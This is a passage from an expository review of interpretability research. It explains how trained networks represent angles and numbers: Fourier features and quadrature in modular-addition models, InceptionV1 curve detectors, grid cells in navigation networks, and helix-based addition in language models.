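Even a perfect wave of a single frequency gives the right answer a score only slightly higher than those of its neighbours on the circle. With p = 113, the next answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998, times as much, so a little noise could reverse their order. Adding several frequencies helps because answers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. If the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network have equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6.

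A network that uses the Pizza algorithm has a second reason to use several circles. When a and b are as close to opposite as they can be on a circle of 113 points, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is about 0.014, so that circle contributes almost nothing. The same pair is rarely close to opposite on all the other circles. In Zhong and colleagues' network, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

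The required number of circles grows slowly with p. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that, with high probability, a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to produce a clear gap between right and wrong answers. The number of frequencies in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

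### Weights on paper, and why training finds them

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that work without training, for a layer whose neurons square their input. A neuron has input weights cos(wa + φ₁) and cos(wb + φ₂) and output weights cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random. The square contains the term cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), and the output weights cancel its phase. Every other term keeps a random phase, so these terms average out over many neurons, much as in the random sampling behind Barron's bound. Because the two inputs have separate phases, the factor that depends on a − b also averages out, so opposite pairs are not a problem.

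A wider network of this kind has more copies of the same frequencies with different phases, but no additional features. Its accuracy rises because the unwanted terms cancel better. Gromov found that trained networks have nearly the same structure but reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons, since training can coordinate the phases, which a random draw can't do. Gromov also found by experiment that the formula works with ReLU, but didn't prove it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with random phases, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the ReLU layer gets wider.

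*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why gradient descent finds such weights, based on the margin. The margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. Under weak regularisation, the best solutions approach the largest margin possible for a given total size of weights. The paper proves that in every largest-margin solution for a layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, each neuron uses a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency appears somewhere in the network.

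Each neuron uses a single frequency because splitting its amplitude between frequencies would reduce its contribution to the average margin. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three amplitudes, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. The sum of the squared amplitudes is fixed. If a neuron divides this sum equally between two frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by 2√2. Together, the two products give about 71% of what one frequency would give.

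The theorem applies to networks whose neurons square their inputs, and it assumes an unusual measure of weight size and training on all pairs. In Morwani and colleagues' ReLU networks with ordinary regularisation, the strongest frequency held about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights. The theorem also predicts that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies will appear, whereas Nanda and colleagues found five. McCracken and colleagues traced this difference to the architecture. They found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, but they don't know why.

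*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows 512 ReLU neurons as they train on all pairs for p = 23. Each neuron ended with one frequency and an output phase twice its input phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle and the weights were almost equal, as the integral requires. For squaring neurons, the paper also proves that the frequency that starts out largest and with the best-matched phases grows exponentially faster than the others in the same neuron, so the random starting weights determine which frequency a neuron ends up with.

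*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports a similar grouping in a network of 18 squaring neurons, which learned the frequencies in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone on this task does not necessarily settle on one frequency.

### Each neuron as one rectangle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained from the weights how the MLP layer doubles the angle, at least for networks with constant attention. Nanda and colleagues had left this unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every input and established that it doubles the angle, but not how. Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers with p = 59 and 512 neurons and studied one of them closely.

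That network used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. At k = 12, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99).

A weighted sum over such neurons approximates an integral by quadrature, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under the integrand. The rectangle's height is the integrand's value at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights.

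Evenly spread phases would make this accurate, but Yip and colleagues' evidence for even spacing is rather weak. At k = 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were drawn independently at random, the gaps would also have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. The average gap implies about 116 neurons. By a rough calculation, 116 random phases with equal weights would typically leave an error of about 20% of the wave's amplitude. The sum in the trained network was much more accurate, so training must have coordinated the phases and widths in some way that can't be seen from the gaps alone.

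Yip and colleagues measured the error in two ways. First they computed the quadrature sum for all inputs and compared it with the integral. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

Then they derived a limit on the error without checking each input. The integrand's slope is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these allowances takes one pass through the neurons, and the total is valid for every a, b and c. After they added a further allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double, the bounds were between 48% and 70%.

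These bounds are loose, but they are better than the 100% error guaranteed by predicting that the neurons add up to zero. Yip and colleagues treat an explanation as better if it lets someone verify a claim about the network with less work. Running the network on every pair gives exact results without requiring any understanding of it, but the work grows with the number of pairs times the number of weights. The work in Yip and colleagues' calculation grows only with the number of neurons plus p.

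The bound is loose because the method assumes that every rectangle errs in the same direction, although most overshoots cancel undershoots. In the hand example with eight evenly spaced neurons, the method allows an error of 185% of the amplitude, while the true worst case is 18%. With sixteen neurons, the method allows 93%, and the true worst case is 4%. Yip and colleagues didn't find an efficient way to use the cancellation to tighten the bound.

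The result held for most of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency. Yip and colleagues repeated the error calculations on these 100 networks, which gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 82% of the combinations, the measured errors were all below 10%, and the median bound for those combinations was 47% of the error from predicting zero.

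The bound covers only part of the network. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the bound applies to the |x|/2 term at each neuron's main frequency. The x/2 term should integrate to zero, but in the trained network it leaves a small contribution. The bound omits that contribution, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, the biases and the path that bypasses the MLP layer. It therefore doesn't guarantee any of the network's final scores, or that the network answers correctly.

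Some of the omitted parts change which formula fits better. The network's complete scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though constant attention should favour the Pizza. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |x| half, R² was 0.85 for the Clock and 0.99 for the Pizza. Much of the difference comes from a weak response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. On its own, this response adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the scores. This term favours the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the matching extra circles but thought they had little effect on the predictions.

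### What a neuron's label leaves out

Every neuron in these networks has a short, accurate description, such as "frequency 12, phase 45°". Together with the neuron's amplitude, this description predicts the activation on almost any input, but it is much less informative about what the neuron is for. In the eight-neuron example, the neurons at 45° and −45° write waves that peak a quarter of a circle away from the right answer, one on each side. Each on its own pushes the scores towards wrong answers.

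The integral explains why they are there. The explanation relies on two facts that no single label contains, that the phases cover the circle and that output phases are double the input phases. These facts are enough to predict which pairs will be hard and roughly how fast the error falls as neurons are added. Shifting every input phase by the same amount and every output phase by twice that amount should also leave the result nearly unchanged, so these networks are close to the case of interchangeable samples.

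The formula for a neuron's input also implies that, for any sum, about half the pairs with that sum activate a given neuron. For example, if a + b = 0, the input is 2 cos(wa) cos φ, which is positive for about half the values of a. Whether the neuron is active therefore carries almost no information about the answer. The information is in how strongly it is active, since its average activation over all pairs with a given sum is proportional to |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)|. A researcher who labeled the neuron based only on which inputs activate it would miss its connection with the sum.

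### Deeper networks and other groups

McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers and found that the first-layer neurons in all of them were close to single waves. In their view, every network carries out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that a number between 0 and 90 with remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a wave still sorts the numbers into rough groups according to where they fall on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate.

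This account is mostly about how frequencies combine, while the quadrature account is about how neurons combine within a frequency. McCracken and colleagues say that their theory doesn't determine how many neurons each frequency needs. The hand calculation partly settles this for the Pizza, where sixteen evenly spaced phases are enough to reduce the error to 4%. McCracken and colleagues also describe neurons as active only on a group that contains the answer, which is harder to reconcile with the calculation above unless "active" means strongly active.

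Neurons in deeper networks are somewhat less simple. In MLPs with up to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron's input with a fitted sum of waves in a and b and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked only for the first layer. Neurons in later layers often combined waves in a and b with waves in a + b, so part of the answer had already formed before the network computed its final scores.

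*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same pattern in an image generator that receives pictures of a and b and draws a picture of their sum. The model's attention layers carry the separate waves for a and b, and the inputs to its MLP neurons contain their products.

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining two members into a third. The shuffles, or permutations, of a deck of cards form another, in which the order of combination matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' analysis to such groups, with matrices in place of rotations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations in the same way and found circuits based on subsets of the group instead. Morwani and colleagues' theorem supports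 the matrix account for permutations of up to five objects, but again only for squaring neurons. Researchers disagree less about groups closer to ordinary addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single frequencies and aligned phases in a network that adds modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time.

Multiplication modulo p looked like an exception because trained networks seemed to use every frequency, as did the working weights that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gave for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this apparent complexity came from the analysis. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When one orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size,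 the embedding has only a few frequencies and the neurons again fall into clean groups. The same neurons would seem to have no short description if one plotted them against the numbers in their usual order.

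## Experiments on vision and navigation networks: angle and location

In modular addition, researchers know the exact function the network has to compute. Networks trained on photographs or simulated movement also handle angles and positions, but nobody can write down in advance what they should compute in the intermediate steps.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014. Its best-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in an early layer called 3b, each of which responds most strongly to curves at one orientation. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same neurons at every position in the image.

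In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured the tuning curves in two ways. First they rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons and recorded the whole group. Each neuron's activation formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. Then they drew artificial curves, which let them vary orientation and radius separately. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The responses were less smooth than the bumps suggest, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

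A neuron's input is close to zero for curves about 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation, and negative beyond that. If the ten preferred orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and a clear curve would activate two or three neurons.

One neuron's activation isn't enough to determine a curve's orientation. A moderate value can come from a good curve at slightly the wrong angle, or from a flat or broken curve at the right angle. The neighbouring neurons help distinguish these cases, because rotating a curve should strengthen one neighbour and weaken the other, while a defect should weaken both.

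To test how completely the label "curve detector" describes one neuron, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and compared the result with the neuron's responses. Strong activations were reliably curves, but they were also rare. When images are weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves make up only 55% of the total. *Curve Detectors* attributes much of the rest to noise and to faint curves that a person misses. Later layers add up weak activations as well as strong ones, so uncertainty about the weak ones matters more than it would for a neuron that only switched on or off.

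### Weights that rotate with the angle

The ten neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. As Olah and colleagues described in 2020, the positive weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation lie along an arc. A small curve at any point on the arc excites the later neuron if it runs in the right direction. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

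Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that this pattern rotates with the preferred orientation. If T rotates a neuron into the next member of its family, then approximately

weight from a to b = weight from T(a) to T(b)

where the spatial arrangement of the weights rotates too. A description of one detector's weights therefore nearly describes the other nine. The match is imperfect because the preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, and the clearest published example uses four detectors selected for their clean weights.

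In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this understanding by building a small replacement network with weights set by hand. Its artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations, but lacked their tolerance for different colours and textures. The replacement is still better evidence than a tuning curve, because it probably wouldn't have worked if the researchers had misread the original weights.

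The exact number of curve detectors, ten, doesn't seem to matter. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* also describes a network whose design forced half of its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly but still learned curve detectors. The ten detectors look like samples from a continuous range of orientations, though with so few samples, the particular orientations still matter to later layers.

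Later layers don't necessarily need the angle as a number. A circle detector in the next layer, for example, detects the shape by adding up the outputs of curve detectors of every orientation, each at its own position around the circle.

### Curve detectors in the gaps

The preferred orientations of the curve neurons in layer 3b have two large gaps between them. Double curve neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found features for curves at orientations that no single neuron preferred. Other features closely matched the known curve neurons.

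Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, which contributed mainly to three dictionary features. Two of these each detected a single curve, and the third responded to both. When Gorton trained new SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, so the double-curve feature was probably a failure of the SAE. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives these cases as examples, but did not count such cases systematically.

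The new features may be detectors that the network really has but that nobody could see by studying one neuron at a time, or the SAE may only have divided a continuous range more finely than the neurons do. A tuning curve with a bump in the gap fits both explanations.

### Ten neurons in place of 480

The term "superposition" in interpretability comes from a circuit in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that the network spread the output of a car detector over neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was saving neurons by storing the unrelated car feature among the dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, argued in October 2026 that this conclusion was mistaken because no later neuron reads the combination back out.

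Cammarata also tested the effect of a shortage of neurons by reducing layer 3b from 480 neurons to ten and retraining it from scratch, according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. Layer 3b has no residual stream, so information can't bypass it. If a network short of neurons packs unrelated features together, these ten should have become unreadable mixtures.

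All ten neurons could still be described, but they detected broader features. One neuron for "curves and rings" covered what ten detectors for different angles had covered, and two neurons for circles replaced a more varied set. The news report wrongly says that all 480 original neurons detected curves; *Curve Detectors* counts ten in that layer. But the result agrees with Cammarata's own summary that neurons in smaller networks cover coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

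This is evidence against one prediction of superposition, but weaker evidence about population codes. A neuron that responds to curves at every orientation can't indicate which orientation is present, so unless the other nine neurons carry that information, the network discarded the angle when it ran out of capacity. 雷峰网 also reports that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Gorton's examples.

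### A ring of neurons that stores an angle

A curve detector always has the image as input, but an animal turning in the dark has to remember its heading and update it from its own movements. Neuroscientists proposed a circuit for this, called a ring attractor, in the 1990s, and later experiments confirmed it in the fruit fly, according to Dorrell and Whittington's review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026).

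We can picture the neurons in a circle, one for each heading. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away, so activity gathers into a single bump that persists without outside input. The bump's position represents the heading. Since every neuron has the same connections relative to its own place on the ring, the bump can rest anywhere.

Two more rings of neurons move the bump. Each neuron in the first ring receives input from the heading neuron at the same angle and a signal that grows with the speed of a right turn. It sends its output back to the heading ring, shifted slightly to the right. The second ring does the same for left turns. When the animal isn't turning, the outputs of the two rings balance. During a right turn, the first ring's output is stronger, so activity grows on the right side of the bump and fades on the left.

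The algebra is short if one again ignores ReLU and lets the bump be a cosine, cos(θ − φ), where φ is the stored heading and θ is a neuron's preferred heading. Let each copy be shifted by δ, and let v be the turning speed on a scale from −1 to 1. The two copies add up to

½(1 + v) cos(θ − φ − δ) + ½(1 − v) cos(θ − φ + δ) = A cos(θ − φ − ε), with tan ε = v tan δ

This is the same bump, moved by the angle ε. With δ = 10°, it moves 10 degrees when v = 1, about 5 degrees when v = 0.5, and not at all when v = 0. The height A is slightly below 1 unless the animal turns at full speed, so the connections between neighbours have to restore its height after each step. Repeating the update adds up the turns to give the total change in heading.

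Because the network computes each heading from the previous one, small errors accumulate, whereas an error in the sum in the feedforward examples affects only one output.

### From headings to places

The same idea works for location, which requires two coordinates. However, a finite number of neurons must represent ground that has no natural end. One solution is to arrange the neurons on a sheet and join its opposite edges. A bump that leaves at one edge comes back at the other, so each neuron becomes active at regularly spaced places.

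Rats have neurons that behave like this. Grid cells, in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, are active wherever the animal crosses a point of a triangular lattice. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), Burak and Fiete showed that an attractor network can accurately track position from velocity signals (path integration) while producing similar lattices. Dorrell and Whittington report that more recent measurements of the connections between entorhinal neurons match the shifted pattern that such models require.

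Grid cells come in modules. All cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Dorrell and Whittington explain that this suits path integration because the active cell and the animal's step determine which cell should be active next, whichever lattice point the animal is on. But a whole module responds identically at many places. Modules with different spacings resolve this ambiguity, as several frequencies do in modular addition. Along a line, a module that repeats every 30 cm and another that repeats every 40 cm jointly repeat only every 120 cm.

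Dorrell and Whittington note that if a given step must update the code by the same matrix wherever the animal starts, the code must consist of a small number of Fourier features. The pair (cos kx, sin kx) satisfies this condition because a step rotates it by the same angle from any starting point, just as adding b does in modular addition.

### Networks that learn to track their position

Several groups tested whether training alone would produce grid cells. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, to convert a series of movements into positions. Cueva and Wei (2018) found grid-like units and others that responded in parallel bands, but many of the grids were square rather than triangular. Banino and colleagues (2018) found somewhat grid-like units in a larger network trained to navigate. Sorscher and colleagues obtained one module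 of clear triangular lattices, and later questioned whether Banino's units were more grid-like than smoothed noise.

Sorscher and colleagues trained their network to predict the activity of artificial place cells, each of which responds around one location, rather than to output coordinates. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that this choice produced the grids. They found that recurrent networks almost always learned to track position but almost never developed grid-like units unless researchers chose and fine-tuned the targets to produce them.

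The shape of the targets shows how this can happen. Each artificial place cell had a central bump with a dip around it, which one gets by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one. If the widths are s and 2s and the two have equal total weight, the strength of a wave with frequency k in the target is proportional to

exp(−s²k²/2) − exp(−2s²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at about k = 0.96/s, a wavelength of about 6.5s. Targets with s = 12 cm therefore favour waves about 78 cm long even before training. A plain Gaussian has no such peak. Combining waves of the favoured length while keeping activations nonnegative gives a triangular lattice.

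Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids appear under exactly the conditions their theory predicts. Dorrell and Whittington agree that sensitivity to settings doesn't refute the theory, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the targets a more serious problem, since plain Gaussians fit real place cells better. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

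Networks can also develop grids without place-cell targets. Schaeffer and colleagues later obtained several grid modules by training a network to keep distant places distinct and preserve short distances, with limits on its activity. The objection about design choices still applies to some extent, because the researchers chose those constraints too.

Grid-like units are also weak evidence of path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports them in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Even in standard recurrent networks that do track position, the grid units may not do the tracking. Dorrell and Whittington describe experiments by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues in which the networks could still integrate movement without their grid cells. Units that respond in parallel bands seemed to do the integration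 instead. Chu and colleagues explained this result by showing that the network splits the problem into two one-dimensional ones, with a ring attractor tracking movement along each of two directions. The neurons in each ring look like band cells because the ring represents only one coordinate. The training objective then favors building grid cells from these neurons.

The units with the most striking tuning curves in these networks were therefore unnecessary for the computation. The trained networks also differ in this way from the attractor models, in which grid cells are essential to path integration.

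### Describing a network by its dynamics

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to analyse recurrent networks without interpreting any neuron. With its input held constant, such a network is a rule F that turns its current state h, the list of all its activations, into the next state F(h). Fixed-point analysis searches for states that the rule leaves unchanged. Starting from many different states, a computer adjusts h to minimise

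q(h) = ½ ‖F(h) − h‖²

A state with q = 0 is a fixed point. States where q is very small are also useful, because the network changes slowly near them.

Close to a fixed point, F is almost linear, so the eigenvalues of its matrix of derivatives determine how a small disturbance changes over time. If an eigenvalue is 0.5, a disturbance in the corresponding direction halves at every step. The disturbance persists if the eigenvalue is 1 and grows if it is above 1.

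Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network that had to remember three separate bits. The network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and unstable points between them that guided it from one memory to another.

In an ideal ring attractor with no turning signal, the fixed points form a closed loop. A disturbance along the loop changes the stored angle and persists, so its eigenvalue is 1. All other disturbances die out. A turning signal pushes the state around the loop. In a trained network, the loop usually consists of slow points rather than exact fixed points, and the stored angle drifts slightly.

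This account doesn't include neurons. A change of coordinates that mixed them together would leave the loop and its eigenvalues intact, so two networks with completely different tuning curves can have the same description.

The method does not explain how the weights produce the loop. In a network that tracks two coordinates with two rings, the fixed points would form a doughnut-shaped surface, with two eigenvalues close to 1. That would show what the network stores, but not whether band cells or grid cells update it. Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues had to examine the neurons to find that out.

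## Arithmetic inside language models

A language model picks up ordinary addition while learning to predict text, and its neurons also have to handle everything else in that text, whereas a network trained only on modular addition can devote every neuron to that task. Researchers usually study this ability with prompts such as "36+59=", which the model has to answer without writing out any working. Most have chosen models that treat each small whole number as a single token. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999. As in the modular addition experiments, these tokens are arbitrary labels, so the model has to learn from text that 59 ends in 9 and comes after 58.

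### Digit circles

When Llama 3 8B gets a long sum wrong, its answer usually resembles the correct one in its digits rather than in its value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that most of its errors on sums of seven numbers were multiples of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A model that added numbers as positions on a noisy number line would tend to miss by 1 or 2 instead.

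Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the model's activations to a point on a circle, where the ten digits lie 36 degrees apart. On numbers left out of the training set, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. Probes for other number bases mostly scored 20% or less. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

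They also tested whether Llama uses these circles. On prompts like "375+0=", they moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar edit along a straight number line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in some other way, or had already copied it elsewhere before the edit.

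The probes' accuracy doesn't prove that each digit has its own circle. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 99 lay evenly on one circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Rotating that circle by 4.5 steps puts the middle of each group of ten where its tens digit would be on a circle of ten digits. Every number is then within 16.2 degrees of its correct digit, short of the 18-degree boundary with the next digit. A linear probe could therefore read the tens digit perfectly even if the model had no separate representation of tens. With some noise, the probe's mistakes would fall mostly on numbers that end in 0 or 9.

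### Long waves and short waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. They calculated how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, and split that pattern into waves along the number line.

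The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 raises either all the even numbers or all the odd ones. The long waves raise a broad range of numbers around the answer. Zhou and colleagues filtered each group of waves out of the layers' outputs and measured the model's accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
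| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the MLP layers' long waves, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the attention layers' short waves, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly determine its remainders. But the MLP layers must also supply some short waves, because removing these waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

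The short waves come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed none and reached only 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54%, but it reached 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole representation. They studied three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their formula, the residual stream at the token for a number a is approximately

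C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C assigns each of the nine functions a direction in the residual stream. The term a gives a straight line, and each period T adds a circle. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination of a line and several circles a generalised helix.

To test the helix formula, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations at that number's token, and measured how much the score of the intended answer rose. At the layer where each replacement worked best, the real activations for the intended number raised the score by 8.34, the helix formula by 7.21, and the formula's circles without its line by 6.83. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a ninth-degree polynomial by 3.09.

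Two controls make it less likely that the formula succeeds merely because it is flexible. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answer, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the rest. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the entire activation vector. But the formula does not fully account for numbers in general. It did worse than the nine main directions of variation when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0.

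### Adding 36 and 59 by adding angles

The helix supports addition in the same way as the circles in modular addition networks, by adding angles. On a circle with period T, the number a lies at 360° × a/T:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
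| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

Adding 36 and 59 on the circle with period 100 requires no carrying, because 36 hundredths of a turn plus 59 hundredths makes 95 hundredths. With a separate circle for each digit, the tens would give 3 + 5 = 8, and another step would be needed to carry the 1 and turn the 8 into a 9.

Using several circles also protects the answer from noise here. On the circle with period 100, an error of 2 degrees can turn 95 into 94 or 96, while the same mistake on the circle with period 10 takes an error of 18 degrees. If each circle raises the scores of numbers near its angle, and all four circles have equal weight, then 95 scores 4, and 94 and 96 score 1.12. The next highest scores after 95 are 3.81, for 85 and 105, because they match 95 on every circle except the one with period 100.

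An addition method like this should therefore tend to give answers that are off by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Failing to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but they found that these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

The four circles can't separate 95 from 195, since every period divides 100. The straight line could separate them, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons whose effect on the scores had a period of 200. The line alone would not be precise enough for addition. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got over 80% of them right.

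GPT-J does the addition in stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores. Zhou and colleagues found a different division of work between attention and MLP layers. In GPT-J, most of the important attention heads only move the inputs, and the MLP layers build the entire helix, including the parts with short periods. The division Zhou and colleagues found may be specific to GPT-2-XL or to its extra training.

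Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the MLP layers turn two helices into one. Yip and colleagues explained the same step in modular addition as quadrature, but nobody in this line of work has shown that a language model uses quadrature too.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also examines individual neurons in GPT-J. With about 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their average values, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The paper fits the input to each of these 4,587 neurons with linear and sinusoidal functions of a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the accuracy. This is a good result for a model trained on ordinary text, but far from the near-perfect substitution that Nanda and colleagues achieved in their small network. Some of the fitted sinusoids also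 depend on a + b, so they describe neurons that already have access to the sum and don't explain how the model computes it.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one, partly from the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four arithmetic operations, and argued that the models use no general algorithm. Instead, each important neuron implements a simple rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits the most rules or fits them most strongly.

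The important neurons are again sparse. In Llama 3 8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer of the second half of the network were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. This is 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 for each operation. For any two operations, a little over half of the neurons important to either were important to both.

To find the rules, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. They recognised recurring patterns by eye. Some neurons responded to a range of values, others to a remainder or to numbers with particular digits, and others when the two numbers were equal. For division, some neurons also favoured a few unrelated results.

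A program then compared every neuron with every rule. If k prompts satisfied a rule, the program took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many of them satisfied the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplied the activation by how much the neuron's output vector raised the correct answer's score. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

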